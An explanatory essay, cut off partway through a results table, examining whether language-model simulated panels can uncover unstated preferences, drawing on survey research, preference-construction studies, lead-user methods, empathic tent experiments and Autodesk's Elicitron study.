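# Can Simulated Panels Reveal Unstated Public Preferences About AI Behaviour?

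## What it means to hold a preference without stating it

A latent preference is one that a person holds but does not mention in answer to an open question, though they would recognise or act on it if someone put it to them. Product designers have looked for such preferences for decades, mostly by interviewing unusual customers and then checking the results with ordinary ones. Social scientists and start-ups can now conduct interviews more cheaply by instructing a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to answer as a particular person they describe. The result is a simulated respondent, and a group of them interviewed or surveyed together is a simulated panel. Such a panel might reveal preferences about AI systems that people have never told anyone, such as how an assistant should word bad news or when it should stop and ask permission.

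Judging whether a panel can do this means knowing what would count as success, and the word "preference" covers several different things.

### Stated, revealed, latent and constructed preferences

Someone looking for a flat tells the letting agent that they want low rent and a short commute. This is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. Over the next month they turn down every flat on a busy road, including the two cheapest. Their choices indicate that they want quiet, and a preference that shows up in choices is a revealed preference. The wish for quiet was latent if they would have agreed that they wanted it had the agent raised noise on the first day. The agent then asks whether they like oak floors or tile, which they have never thought about. They say oak because the last flat they liked had it, but on another afternoon they would have said tile. This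 is a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering the question.

The same terms apply to someone who uses an AI assistant to write emails. They tell the developer that they want speed and accuracy (stated). They switch off the feature that sends replies without showing a draft (revealed). They have never told anyone that the assistant should leave their odd turns of phrase alone, but they agree at once when someone suggests it, and a month later they still pick the version that does so (latent). Their opinion on whether the assistant should use their first name changes with the wording of the question (constructed).

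These categories overlap. "Stated" and "revealed" describe whether the evidence is words or choices. "Latent" and "constructed" describe whether the person already had the preference before anyone collected evidence, which is much harder to establish.

An American poll shows how hard it can be to identify an unstated preference. After the 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 35% of those who answered in their own words named the economy, compared with 58% of those who heard a list of five issues. The extra 23 points may be voters for whom the economy really had mattered most but who did not think to say so. But the list also reduced the number of other answers. Of those asked the open question, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 8% of those who heard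 it. Some voters may therefore have picked the economy because it was the closest option, and the percentages are consistent with either explanation.

### How a language model answers as someone else

A persona prompt turns a general-purpose language model into a simulated respondent. The researcher describes a person, such as a 58-year-old school caretaker in Leeds who uses a chatbot twice a week to write letters for his mother, then adds an instruction to answer as this man would and the interview question. The model estimates from all the text so far which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The caretaker's description is part of that text, so it shifts the estimates and leads to a different reply from the one for a 20-year-old law student. The model usually picks words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies.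 To build a panel, the researcher swaps in other descriptions.

The idea behind simulated panels is that models now pass for people in conversation, so researchers who need to talk to people can query models instead. Recht (2026) describes this idea in *Frontiers in Making up People* but does not believe in it. The simulated caretaker's replies come from patterns in what many people have written, and researchers need real caretakers to establish whether those patterns match what caretakers want.

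### Four reasons why people do not say what they want

The simplest reason a preference goes unstated is that nobody asked about it. People answer the question they are given, so a developer who asks about speed will hear about speed. A simulated panel is useful here because researchers can put thousands of questions to it in an afternoon, let the interviews move off topic, and collect topics they had not thought to raise. A wrong suggestion does little harm, since the next step is to ask real people about it.

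Sometimes a person has a preference but lacks the words for it. A user might find an assistant's answers "a bit much" and be unable to say why, yet reliably choose the version without the compliments if shown both. Language models produce wordings easily, so a simulated panel could supply twenty candidate descriptions of what is wrong, but only the user can say which one fits.

People also hide what they want. Pew Research Center notes that survey respondents understate their drinking, drug use, tax evasion and racial bias, and may overstate their churchgoing and charitable giving, especially when an interviewer is present. A student who wants an assistant to write the whole essay has a similar reason to keep quiet. Survey researchers have techniques for drawing out such opinions, and it is unclear how much a simulated panel would add to them. A simulated student has no reputation to protect,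 but the model learned from text by people who had one, and developers then train most models to give acceptable answers.

The hardest case is a person who lacks the experience that would bring the preference out. *The Synthesis of Preference*, by Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, gives the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate. The child may already have a disposition towards sweet foods, which becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli once the child has tasted both. Another example is the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive remote control. Before it went on sale, nobody could have had a preference about the remote, but many players may have had a strong disposition towards lifelike games. Likewise, a person who has never left an AI agent to work alone for a day does not know what they would want in its end-of-day report.

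Designers deal with this by finding lead users, people who have a need before most of the market does. A simulated panel can draw on whatever these people have written, but if nobody has yet experienced the situation, the model has to extrapolate. The case also does not fit the definition of a latent preference neatly, since the child might not recognise a taste for chocolate from a description and would have to eat some. To confirm such a preference, researchers would have to let people have the experience as well as ask them about it.

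A simulated panel therefore looks most promising for preferences that people haven't been asked about or can't put into words. It looks doubtful for preferences they hide, and weakest where the experience is new to everyone. Unfortunately, much of what developers would like to know about future AI systems falls into this last group.

### When the question makes the preference

So far this assumes that there is something in the person to find. Two bodies of research give reason to doubt it.

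In the late 1950s the political scientist Philip Converse and his colleagues asked the same Americans the same policy questions twice, about two years apart. On a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side both times, compared with the ten expected from coin tosses. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion on the issue and had answered anyway. The biographical article *Philip Converse* traces his name for such unstable views, "non-attitudes", to a 1970 essay. Answers were much steadier among people who had raised an issue unprompted as a concern elsewhere in the interview. A latent preference is by definition one that people do not bring up, so anyone looking for latent preferences is looking among the people whose answers, in Converse's data, were least reliable.

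The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found another kind of instability among people with money at stake. They offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

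People may choose the bet with better odds over one with larger winnings, yet put a higher price on the second. This contradicts the assumption in standard economic theory that two equivalent ways of asking will produce the same ranking. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic attributes the reversal to the form of the question. Naming a price draws attention to the size of the winnings because both are sums of money, while choosing gives more weight to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. From this and similar work, Slovic concludes that people often form a preference when asked, based on whatever the question makes prominent.

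Judgements about AI show both problems. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied the ratings of chatbot answers that developers use to train models. One person scored the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude because a greeting offers almost nothing to have a preference about. Another person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another. The researchers read that as a constructed preference, since the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. Of 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares do not apply to ratings in general, because the researchers looked only at cases that were already inconsistent.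 In the wider set of near-duplicate pairs from which the 44 came, about a fifth differed by at least 15 points.

### Telling a latent preference from a constructed one

Constructed preferences need not go all the way down. Kivetz and colleagues cite a formula by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson that has room for both kinds:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

V is how much a person values an option x when they meet it among a set of options S. The term v(x) is the option's value to them in any setting, g(x, S) is what the setting adds or takes away, and θ is the weight of the setting. A latent preference is a difference in v that nobody has measured yet, while a preference created by the question comes from g. The practical way to distinguish them is to change the setting and see which preferences stay the same.

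Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs that a preference is genuine. It lasts over time, holds under equivalent wordings, predicts what the person actually chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes. Some direct evidence supports the first sign. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a short commute or a private office, before they saw any job offers. The students then chose between two evenly matched offers and rated the features again. Their ratings had moved to favour the job they picked. A week later the ratings were back near where they had started, and in a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift was gone within 15 minutes. However, the average weight that students in the first experiment gave to the drawbacks of their chosen job, on a scale from 0 to 8, fell from 5.7 to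 4.57 at the decision and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. With so few students that may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a week is always long enough for such shifts to fade.

A preference that fades probably came from the question, but a preference that lasts is weaker evidence that the person already held it. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson's case for inherent preferences, points out that stable preferences are compatible with construction, because a person who builds an answer from the same materials each time will keep arriving at the same answer. Repetition can even produce the stability. Slovic notes that preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets, where people faced the same decisions repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Their eventual consistency is little evidence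 that they held those preferences beforehand.

Recognition is an even weaker test. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), experimenters swapped people's stated preferences between AI answers, and the people did not notice. If people will accept as their own a preference opposite to the one they expressed, their agreement with a researcher's suggestion proves little. Later choices are better evidence, especially those made where nobody mentions the preference. Even then, Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is hard to test whether a given choice came from an inherent disposition or from the circumstances. Stability and later choices can rule out non-attitudes and short-lived constructed preferences, but they cannot prove that a preference existed before anyone asked. A designer may care less about that than about whether the preference lasts.

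### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose a simulated panel yields the finding that people want an assistant to tell them when it is guessing, and that they do not think to say so. That finding contains three claims:

- The panel produces the preference.
- Real people hold it.
- Real people do not state it unprompted.

Evidence for the first comes from the panel alone. The simulated respondents have to raise the matter without a hint from the interviewer, and they should raise it again in new runs and with different wordings of the prompt. If they do, the panel has produced something worth checking, which may be all a developer wanted.

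To show that real people hold the preference, researchers must apply the tests of time, wording and choice to real people. Recht distinguishes forecasts from measurements. Forecasters can often predict an election from economic growth and the president's approval rating without asking voters about the candidates, but this does not measure what voters think. A panel's output is likewise a forecast of what people would say. The forecast may be good, but getting the same answer from a persona prompt a thousand times is evidence about the model rather than about the public.

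The claim that people do not state the preference is easy to forget, but it takes the least effort to check. Researchers can ask a new group an open question about what they want from an assistant, without mentioning guessing, and count how many people bring it up. If half of them do, the preference may be real, but it was never latent, and an ordinary survey would have found it. If almost nobody does, and most of a second group endorse the preference when they hear it, the question may still have created it. Pew Research Center warns that people tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, so the second group should choose between alternatives and answer again some weeks later.

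## How designers find needs that ordinary users do not state

In product design, the counterpart of a latent preference is a latent need, something users would value in a product but do not ask for. For example, many campers might like a tent with the assembly instructions on its side, where nobody can lose them, but few would think to request it.

### Why typical users ask for what they already know

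The best-known method for finding unstated needs comes from Eric von Hippel, a management scholar at MIT. In *Lead Users* (1986), he argued that market researchers rely on people to judge their own needs, and that most people lack the experience to do this for a very new kind of product.

He supported this in *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988) by citing laboratory experiments on problem solving. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring out water with three jars. One group practised on five puzzles with the same roundabout solution, which was to fill jar B, then pour from it into jar A once and into jar C twice. When a later puzzle needed only one pour, from B into C, 81% of this group still took the long route. Nobody without the practice did. Karl Duncker found something similar with objects. People who had just seen a paper clip holding papers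 were less likely to think of bending it into a hook. His experiment had only 14 subjects, but other researchers repeated it with the same result.

Von Hippel inferred that people who use a product every day have trouble imagining a different one, and that standard market research does little to help them. If researchers ask people to compare the cameras on sale, and none develops its own pictures, instant developing cannot come up. A focus group on photography in general might complain about the wait for prints, but somebody would still have to invent the Polaroid camera in response.

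These experiments test how people find solutions, though, which is different from knowing what they need. A person who cannot see how to make a hook from a paper clip may still know that they need a hook. The evidence therefore supports von Hippel's claims about inventions better than his claims about needs. He also limits his argument to fast-changing fields. In slower ones, such as steel or the car industry of the 1980s, new products are similar enough to old ones that typical users can judge them.

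For fast-changing fields, von Hippel proposed interviewing lead users, who face a need months or years before most people and expect a large benefit from meeting it. They can describe the need from experience, and because they expect to benefit so much, they have often tried to solve the problem themselves. A researcher may therefore come away with a working prototype as well as a description of the need. In his account, experience limits what lead users can imagine as much as it limits anyone, but they have already experienced conditions that other people will only meet later. A lead user of AI agents might be an engineer who already leaves a dozen of them working overnight and has written her own software to summarise what they did.

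### From aircraft brakes to cars

The method has four steps. Researchers identify a trend that is changing what a market needs, find the people furthest ahead on it, develop a product concept with them, and test the concept on ordinary users.

Von Hippel (2005), in *Application*, uses antilock brakes to show where lead users may turn up. A car maker that wanted to prevent skids could have talked to stock-car racers, who had learned to pump the brake pedal. Aircraft engineers knew more, because they faced a harder problem. A landing airliner's brakes must absorb hundreds of times as much energy as a car's, and airports can't put salt or sand on icy runways because salt damages the aircraft's body and sand gets into its engines. The aerospace industry had therefore developed a system that prevented skids automatically, and car makers adapted it. A survey of drivers might have shown that they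 disliked skidding, but it would not have led car makers to the aerospace industry.

Lead users are hard to find because nobody keeps a list of people with, for example, a serious braking problem. Von Hippel recommends a method called pyramiding. The researcher asks someone with a strong interest in the subject to name a person who knows more about it, then asks that person the same question. A few calls might lead the researcher from a racing mechanic to an aircraft engineer. Lead users are good at these referrals because many have already looked outside their own field for help.

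### A test with circuit boards

Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tried all four steps on software for laying out printed circuit boards. Expert users identified a clear trend toward packing more components onto each board. The researchers then asked 136 users how dense their boards were and how satisfied they were with their software, among other things. A cluster analysis grouped 38 of them as lead users. Of these, 87% had built their own layout system, compared with 1% of the others.

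Experts from five of the lead-user firms, including Bell Laboratories and Honeywell, met to specify the best system they could. To keep out wishful thinking, the researchers allowed only features that at least one of the firms had already implemented.

The researchers then sent a questionnaire to 173 other users. They described three systems, each at $150,000, and asked people to rank them along with the system they already had. One was the lead users' concept, and another was the best system on the market. The remaining one could lay out curved boards, which most firms would never need. It served as a decoy, because anyone who put it first probably just liked exotic technology. The results, as von Hippel gives them, strongly favoured the lead users' concept:

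| System | First choice | Average chance of buying at $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead users' concept | 78.6% | 51.7% |
| Respondent's current system | 9.8% | not asked |
| Curved-board system (decoy) | 6.5% | 26.0% |
| Best system on the market | 4.9% | 20.0% |

In 2005 von Hippel summarised this as a sample of 173 users, over 80% of whom preferred the lead users' concept. But only 71 of the 173 people who received the questionnaire returned a usable one. The 80% is the share among respondents who were not lead users themselves, and the percentages for that group fit 29 people out of 36. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%, but even 65% would be a clear majority.

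Who replied matters more. Von Hippel compared early and late replies and found little difference: 77% of early respondents and 71% of late ones chose the lead users' concept. However, the 102 people who sent back nothing usable might have differed from both groups. Respondents may also have guessed which concept the researchers favoured. Von Hippel thinks the low scores for the decoy and the market leader count against this. They do count against a general taste for novelty, but a respondent trying to please the researchers would also have given those two systems low scores.

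The researchers also varied the price, which is useful because a system that does more for the same money is an easy choice. At $200,000, the average chance of buying the lead users' concept fell to 37.7%, which was still higher than the chance of buying the best system on the market at half the price.

The study is weaker evidence that the need was latent. Before the test, the researchers listed 17 qualities that matter in such software, drawing partly on open-ended interviews with a separate group of users. The list included high-density boards, enough layers and integration with manufacturing, all features of the lead users' concept. Some ordinary users may therefore have been able to state these needs, in which case the lead users' contribution was a design that met them.

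### Forecast sales at 3M

The other well-known test took place at 3M, and von Hippel was again one of the researchers. Between February 1999 and May 2000, five 3M divisions were funding five ideas from lead-user projects and 42 from the company's usual methods, such as focus groups with major customers. Forecast sales in the fifth year averaged $146 million for the lead-user ideas and $18 million for the others. All five lead-user ideas became the basis of major new product lines, compared with one of the 42. The five included equipment that let telephone repair workers share video and data with distant colleagues.

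These sales figures are forecasts. The researchers cut them by 25% because 3M had a record of overestimating sales, but they based that correction on the company's forecasts in general. Sales are surely harder to predict for a new kind of product than for a new version of an old one, and almost all of the comparison ideas were new versions. There were also only five lead-user ideas, so one very optimistic forecast could raise their average a great deal.

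No one assigned projects to the two methods at random. The researchers looked for differences in the teams' abilities, motivation and opportunities and found no major ones, but managers may still have tried the new lead-user method where they expected a breakthrough. The comparison also covers only ideas that 3M had decided to fund, which leaves out two of the seven lead-user projects.

Even an accurate comparison of these forecasts would not show what customers had left unsaid, because a sales forecast is a company's opinion about its customers. Actual sales are better evidence. In one case von Hippel cites, the construction equipment manufacturer Hilti launched a line of pipe hangers based on a lead-user concept, and it became a major commercial success.

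### Who counts as a lead user

All of this assumes that researchers can recognise a lead user. *Measuring Lead Userness* (Paulus, Jordanow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 papers that tried to measure whether people were lead users and found no agreed method. To find out whether someone was ahead of a trend, some researchers asked whether other people saw them as being at the leading edge. Others asked whether they heard about new products early or had improved products themselves. These questions could pick out different people. Someone who reads every phone review, for example, hears about new models early but may have no unmet need. Four of the papers adequately measured only one of von Hippel's two traits.

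Paulus and colleagues instead propose a 30-item questionnaire, with a shorter six-item version. It measures how far ahead of a trend people are through their ideas, information and experience, and how much they expect to benefit through their problems, needs and gains. In a market test on smartphones, e-bikes and refrigerators, participants were willing to pay more for product concepts from people who scored as lead users than for concepts from regular consumers. This suggests that the circuit-board result extends beyond engineers with an expensive technical problem.

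The questionnaire also separates ideas and information from experience of the problem, while von Hippel's account treats them as one. A person can get ideas and information by reading, as a language model would, but experience of the problem is harder to get.

### Putting up a tent in oven mitts

Real lead users are rare, so some designers create substitutes called empathic lead users. These are ordinary people put in unusual conditions, such as being blindfolded, so that they encounter needs they would normally miss. *The Effects of Empathic Experience Design Techniques on Product Design Innovation* (Saunders, 2010) describes a suit that Ford has used since 1999 to show its young engineers what driving is like for older people. The suit stiffens the wearer's joints, and the accompanying goggles and gloves dull sight and touch. Ford credits such suits with changes including wider doors and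 higher seats.

In 2007 Joseph Lin and Carolyn Seepersad, at the University of Texas at Austin, tested the idea on a two-person tent. They described the typical user as a very healthy person aged 15 to 30 who camped a few times a year in warm, sunny weather. They then chose conditions that this person would rarely meet. According to Saunders, who worked in the same laboratory, 20 people took part. Half began with an ordinary conversation about tents. Everyone then put the tent up while commenting on it, then again in the dark while wearing oven mitts.

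The interviewers asked about a fixed list of topics, such as size, weight, cost and setup. *Elicitron* (Ataei, Cheong and colleagues, 2024), which later repeated the study with simulated users, restates the rule for labelling a need latent. A need was latent if it meant a significant change to the tent and fell outside the topics in the questions, or if it showed an innovative insight into the tent or how people use it.

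Saunders reports that the interviews in the dark produced five times as many latent needs as the ordinary assembly did. *Extreme Experience Interviews for Innovative Designs* (Green, Seepersad and Holtta-Otto, 2010) reports a 25-fold increase over conversation alone. The second figure is probably so large because conversation alone revealed very few needs, since few people think of ways to redesign a tent while only talking about it.

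Another problem with both comparisons is that everyone did the interview in the dark last. By then they had put the tent up once, so some of their extra ideas may have come from practice. The order could also have reduced the number of new ideas, if people had used up their best ones before the lights went out. Ataei and colleagues add that the original paper reported averages but not how much individuals varied, so nobody can calculate how easily the difference could have arisen by chance.

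Saunders repeated the experiment with 24 students, each of whom put up the tent in only one condition. The ten who worked in the dark with oven mitts came up with about 2.5 times as many latent needs as the other 14. The effect was half the size of the original, but the study design was better and the difference was statistically significant. The total number of needs was about the same in both groups. But before the interviewer began asking about particular topics, the students in the dark raised fewer of them, an average of 3.7 compared with 5.8. They said nothing about the tent's appearance, which they could not see, and some could not judge its durability because they could not feel the fabric.

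Many of the latent needs came directly from the conditions. Only people in the dark suggested clips that glow or have a texture campers can find by touch. Such clips would help anyone who arrives at a campsite late, but Saunders concedes that some of the other needs may be too specialised to help with a redesign.

Lin and Seepersad's rule also departs from the usual meaning of a latent need, because it counts suggestions that are unusual for a tent without checking whether ordinary campers want them. A request for a built-in chessboard could count, since it is a significant change unrelated to size, weight or cost. The fivefold increase is therefore in unusual suggestions, some of which may be latent needs.

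Later work by the same group does not fill this gap. Green and colleagues taught the technique to engineering students, who redesigned products such as a blender after interviewing people who had only one hand free, with an oven mitt on it. In 103 survey responses, the students gave an average of 4 out of 5 to the statement that these interviews had inspired ideas that were better for average users too. But the students were rating ideas from their own projects, and nobody asked average users. *An Experimental Investigation of the Effectiveness of Empathic Experience Design* (Johnson, Genco and colleagues, 2014) describes as anecdotal much of the earlier evidence that empathic techniques improve engineering designs.

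### Checking the needs of extreme users on everyone else

Dropped kerbs help cyclists and people with pushchairs, but normally only wheelchair users would ask for them. In *Guidelines for Finding Lead User Like Behavior for Latent Need Discovery*, Hölttä-Otto and Raviselvam (2016) present three studies of whether other products also have unstated needs that can be found this way. In each, they start with people whose abilities, age or circumstances make a product harder to use, then look for evidence that other people share their needs.

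The smallest study involved five people with severe visual impairments, three with severe hearing impairments and three with no disability. They photographed everything they used to communicate for a day, discussed the pictures with the researchers, and tried tasks such as finding a ringing phone. Only the disabled participants revealed a need for a camera on both sides of a phone, partly for video calls in sign language, and for software that describes signs and other images aloud. The researchers did not ask the other three participants about these ideas, but Hölttä-Otto and Raviselvam point out that all kinds of people now use both features. The study reported the two needs in 2006, so this was a good prediction. However, most people who use the front camera do not sign, and they may want it for a different reason.

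Another study looked at a wheelchair that engineers had designed for the developing world. The researchers had information on the needs of 125 users there. They also surveyed 31 users in developed countries and interviewed 23, who could watch the chair in use or ride it. Nine of the 23 needs they identified had come only from the developing world. But when asked about problems related to those nine needs, users in developed countries said they had all of them at least occasionally. Getting stuck on rough ground scored 4.22 on a scale where 5 meant "very frequently". These questions named the problem, which makes it easy to agree, and people can have a problem without wanting a particular chair. A successful crowdfunding campaign in 2015 is better evidence, because it shows that some people would pay for a version of the chair.

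The study of everyday tasks came closest to a proper confirmation test, in which researchers ask ordinary people whether they share a preference that another group raised and they did not. The researchers asked 34 people aged 65 or over and 34 people aged 21 to 40 which of 19 tasks they disliked most. Opening a soda can was a problem for 35% of the older group but only 6% of the younger one, or about two people. The researchers then redesigned the can and three other products around the older group's needs. When they asked 30 people from each age group which version they would buy, nobody in the younger group chose the existing can.

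Hardly anyone in the younger group complained about soda cans, but everyone then chose an alternative to the existing can. At first sight, this looks like a latent need. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers offered six water-bottle cap designs. If there were also six can designs, 30 people choosing at random would all avoid the existing one only about once in 240 attempts.

However, they may have avoided the existing can because it looked ordinary. To test for this, the researchers included a decoy, a can with a dent under the pull tab that was meant to be no easier to open, but the dent did make it easier. The study was already under way, so they reclassified the decoy as a redesign and continued without a replacement. Every alternative to the existing can was then both new and easier to open, so people who wanted an easier can and people who wanted a different-looking one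 would have made the same choice. The circuit-board study avoided this flaw because its curved-board system was exotic but not useful to most respondents.

The younger group also may not have begun with a need. They had seen soda cans on the list of tasks but had not picked them. Perhaps cans annoyed them slightly, but less than sewing did. Or perhaps cans did not bother them at all until they saw an easier one beside the old one, in which case the preference was constructed, in Slovic's sense. To distinguish the two, the researchers could have sent people home with both kinds of can and counted which kind they chose a month later.

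Across all four products, an average of 89% of the younger group chose a redesign over the existing version, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Four of the six bottle caps were redesigns, so choosing at random would have given 67% for that product. The average also includes a sewing product, for which the need was not latent, because half of the younger group had already called sewing difficult, compared with 15% of the older group. Finally, 25 of the 30 younger people in the final choice were men, so the group did not represent the general public well.

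Hölttä-Otto and Raviselvam acknowledge that they tested one example of each kind of extreme user, and they do not claim that designing for such users always produces something that others want. The studies support using extreme users as a source of ideas, but they are weaker evidence about how often those ideas reflect latent needs in everyone else.

### What experience and checking each add

The human method gets its force from two things. The informants have met the conditions they describe, and someone asks ordinary users afterwards.

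Experience can reveal details that are hard to guess. Most people could predict that a tent is difficult to put up in the dark, but they may need a few minutes of fumbling to notice that the clips feel just like the fabric around them. Experience also corrects mistakes. For example, someone wearing oven mitts soon finds out whether their idea for a larger zip would help.

It is less clear how much of the method's success depends on physically experiencing these conditions. Saunders suggests comparing people who put up a tent in the dark with people who only imagine doing so. He speculates that the technique may help most simply by making designers identify unusual users and ask how they would use the product. If so, props such as oven mitts are mostly unnecessary. That would be encouraging for simulated panels, since a language model can only work from descriptions of a dark campsite. But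 Saunders did not run the comparison, so the tent studies cannot show how much of the physical experience imagination can replace.

Substitute experience also has limits. Wearing oven mitts for half an hour gives a designer a poor sense of living with arthritis for years. One of Saunders's participants described putting up a tent in near-flood conditions, which no researcher could safely recreate. In a related experiment, students redesigned alarm clocks after handling them while wearing blindfolds, headphones and oven mitts. Some told Saunders that this had made them fixate on designs for disabled people.

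Checking with ordinary users can catch some of these errors, since it shows which of the informants' needs other people share. It is also the step researchers most often leave out. Urban and von Hippel did it for circuit-board software, and Hölttä-Otto and Raviselvam did it for soda cans and wheelchairs. The tent studies went no further than counting suggestions, and the comparison at 3M relied on the company's forecasts.

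When researchers skip this step with real informants, they have at least learned what one person needs. The camper who wanted clips that glow really had struggled to find their clips. A simulated respondent who makes the same request has never used a tent, so until researchers ask real campers, they can't know whether anyone needs the clips.

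## How a simulated panel is built, interviewed and scored

Elicitron, which researchers at the design-software company Autodesk built in 2024, is the most direct attempt to repeat the tent study without people. It replaces the campers with simulated respondents, which its makers call agents, and the oven mitts with a description of someone who has trouble using their hands. It runs on GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed, so its results are weak evidence of what models can do now. Later systems still use much of its procedure.

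### Making twenty different campers

A language model asked to invent a camper tends to produce a typical one, and a panel of twenty near-identical campers is not much better than one camper. Ataei and colleagues compared three ways of getting a more varied panel. In all three, the model wrote a name and description for each agent and a reason for including it.

Parallel generation sends the same request many times at once. This is fast, but each request is sent without information about the others, so the resulting agent descriptions can overlap. To reduce the overlap by filtering, a separate model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar descriptions close together. A clustering program groups neighbouring descriptions, and the system keeps one agent from each group.

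In serial generation, the model writes all the agents in reply to a single request. When it writes the fifteenth camper, the first fourteen are already in the text it is working from, so it is less likely to repeat one. But most models at the time could write only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, enough for roughly 20 agents.

In their first experiment, the researchers made 20 campers with each method, asked them all the same 12 questions, and measured how widely the descriptions and answers spread across the map. One measure was the volume of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every point. On a scale from 0 to 1, serial generation averaged 0.87, compared with 0.36 for parallel generation with filtering and 0.27 without it. A single unusual camper can greatly enlarge the hull, so they also measured the average distance from the centre of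 the group. Serial generation still scored highest, but by a smaller margin, with 0.62 compared with 0.56 for parallel generation with filtering and 0.55 without it. Only serial generation produced a group of campers who worked in service or conservation, such as soldiers, aid workers and field researchers.

Serial generation therefore gave more varied text, which is useful in a search for ideas. But distance on the map measures only how different the answers are. Twenty simulated campers could give very different answers that no real camper would give.

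### One camper, from description to interview

One agent in the second experiment was "Elderly with arthritis", which the researchers wrote by hand. They started from Lin and Seepersad's typical camper, who is young, healthy and out in warm weather, and listed people who differ from that description. Describing an agent with stiff, painful fingers serves the same purpose as having a person wear oven mitts.

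The model then wrote an imagined session with a tent, which Ataei and colleagues say they prompt the agents to "hallucinate". Each step describes the camper's action, observation and challenge. The camper with arthritis tries the zip on the entrance, notices that it is too small to grip, and struggles to open and close the tent. Connecting the poles and stretching the fabric over them hurts. The camper cannot hammer in the stakes, so the tent may not be safe in wind. When packing up, the camper cannot roll the tent tightly enough to fit its bag and has to rely on other people.

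The camper had no real tent, so the complaint that the zip is too small presumably comes from what people with arthritis have often written about zips. The researchers included the session to give the interview something specific to refer back to, since models otherwise tend to give generic answers.

The interview began with an open question about the ideal tent. Eleven more followed, on size, shape, weight, material, safety, durability, aesthetics, ergonomics, cost, setup and transport. The model received each question along with the imagined session and all the earlier answers. The camper with arthritis asked for large zips that are easy to grip, poles that click together, and stakes that twist into the ground instead of being hammered in. On setup, the camper suggested a tent that springs into shape when it comes out of its bag.

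These answers follow sensibly from the story, but nothing in the procedure could correct them. Twisting often hurts people with arthritic hands, so a real camper might have rejected the twist-in stakes after one attempt. The tent that springs into shape is a good idea, but shops had been selling very similar pop-up tents for years.

Other agents' suggestions were just as mixed. A camper in a wheelchair wanted to be able to reach every zip, vent and light while seated, which is plausible and easy to check. A visually impaired camper wanted a floor that slopes gently towards the door, with a path to follow by touch. That might help someone find the way out at night, but the slope would probably be uncomfortable to sleep on.

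### Deciding which needs count as latent

Ataei and colleagues kept Lin and Seepersad's rule, which counts a need as latent if it is either a significant change outside the topics in the questions or an innovative insight. The questions already covered ergonomics, which includes the camper's larger zips, and setup, which includes the self-erecting tent. Each need could therefore count as latent only if it was an innovative insight, and people can reasonably disagree about what is innovative.

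Two raters did the labelling. They each labelled the same tenth of the interviews, discussed their disagreements, then labelled another fifth separately to see how well they agreed. Both marked 109 phrases in that fifth as latent. One rater marked 21 that the other did not, and the other marked 24 that the first did not. The researchers summarised this with an F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

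TP (true positives) is the number of items marked correctly, FP (false positives) is the number marked wrongly, and FN (false negatives) is the number missed. The score is 1 if there are no mistakes and 0 if nothing is marked correctly. Treating one rater's labels as the correct answers gives a score of 218/263, or 0.83. The raters then divided up the remaining 70% of the interviews.

The third experiment tested whether GPT-4-Turbo could take over this job. The researchers chose 20 needs that the raters had labelled latent and 20 that they had not, and gave the model three sets of instructions:

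| Instructions to the model | Latent needs found, out of 20 | Ordinary needs wrongly marked, out of 20 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition of "latent" | 16 | 6 | 0.76 |
| The raters' rule | 17 | 0 | 0.92 |
| The rule, plus step-by-step reasoning | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |

Supplying the rule cut the mistakes from ten to three. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut them to two, too small a difference to mean much on 40 items.

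The model's score of 0.95 isn't directly comparable with the 0.83 that the raters managed with each other, because the raters had a harder task. They had to pick phrases out of whole answers, while the model only had to label each phrase it was given as a latent need or not. Half of the 40 items were latent, but a real set of interviews may contain a much smaller share. If one need in ten were latent and the model kept the same error rates, then in a list of 1,000 needs it would find 95 of the 100 latent ones and wrongly mark 45 of the other 900. About a third of the needs it marked as latent would be mistakes.

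The correct answers in this test were the raters' labels. The model learned to apply a rule about what is unusual in a tent roughly as two people at Autodesk did, so it could score a perfect 1 without identifying anything that campers want.

### Did the panel beat real campers?

The claim that made Elicitron attractive came from its second experiment, in which the researchers interviewed three sets of 20 agents. The model generated the first set serially and without steering. For the second set, the researchers gave the model Lin and Seepersad's description of the typical camper and told it to create people who were not typical. They wrote the third set themselves.

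| How the agents were made | Examples | Average latent needs per agent | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | Festival-goer, high school teacher, Arctic explorer | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, with steering | Winter camper, person with a physical disability | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| By hand | Elderly with arthritis, hunter, amputee camper | 10.9 | 2.3 |

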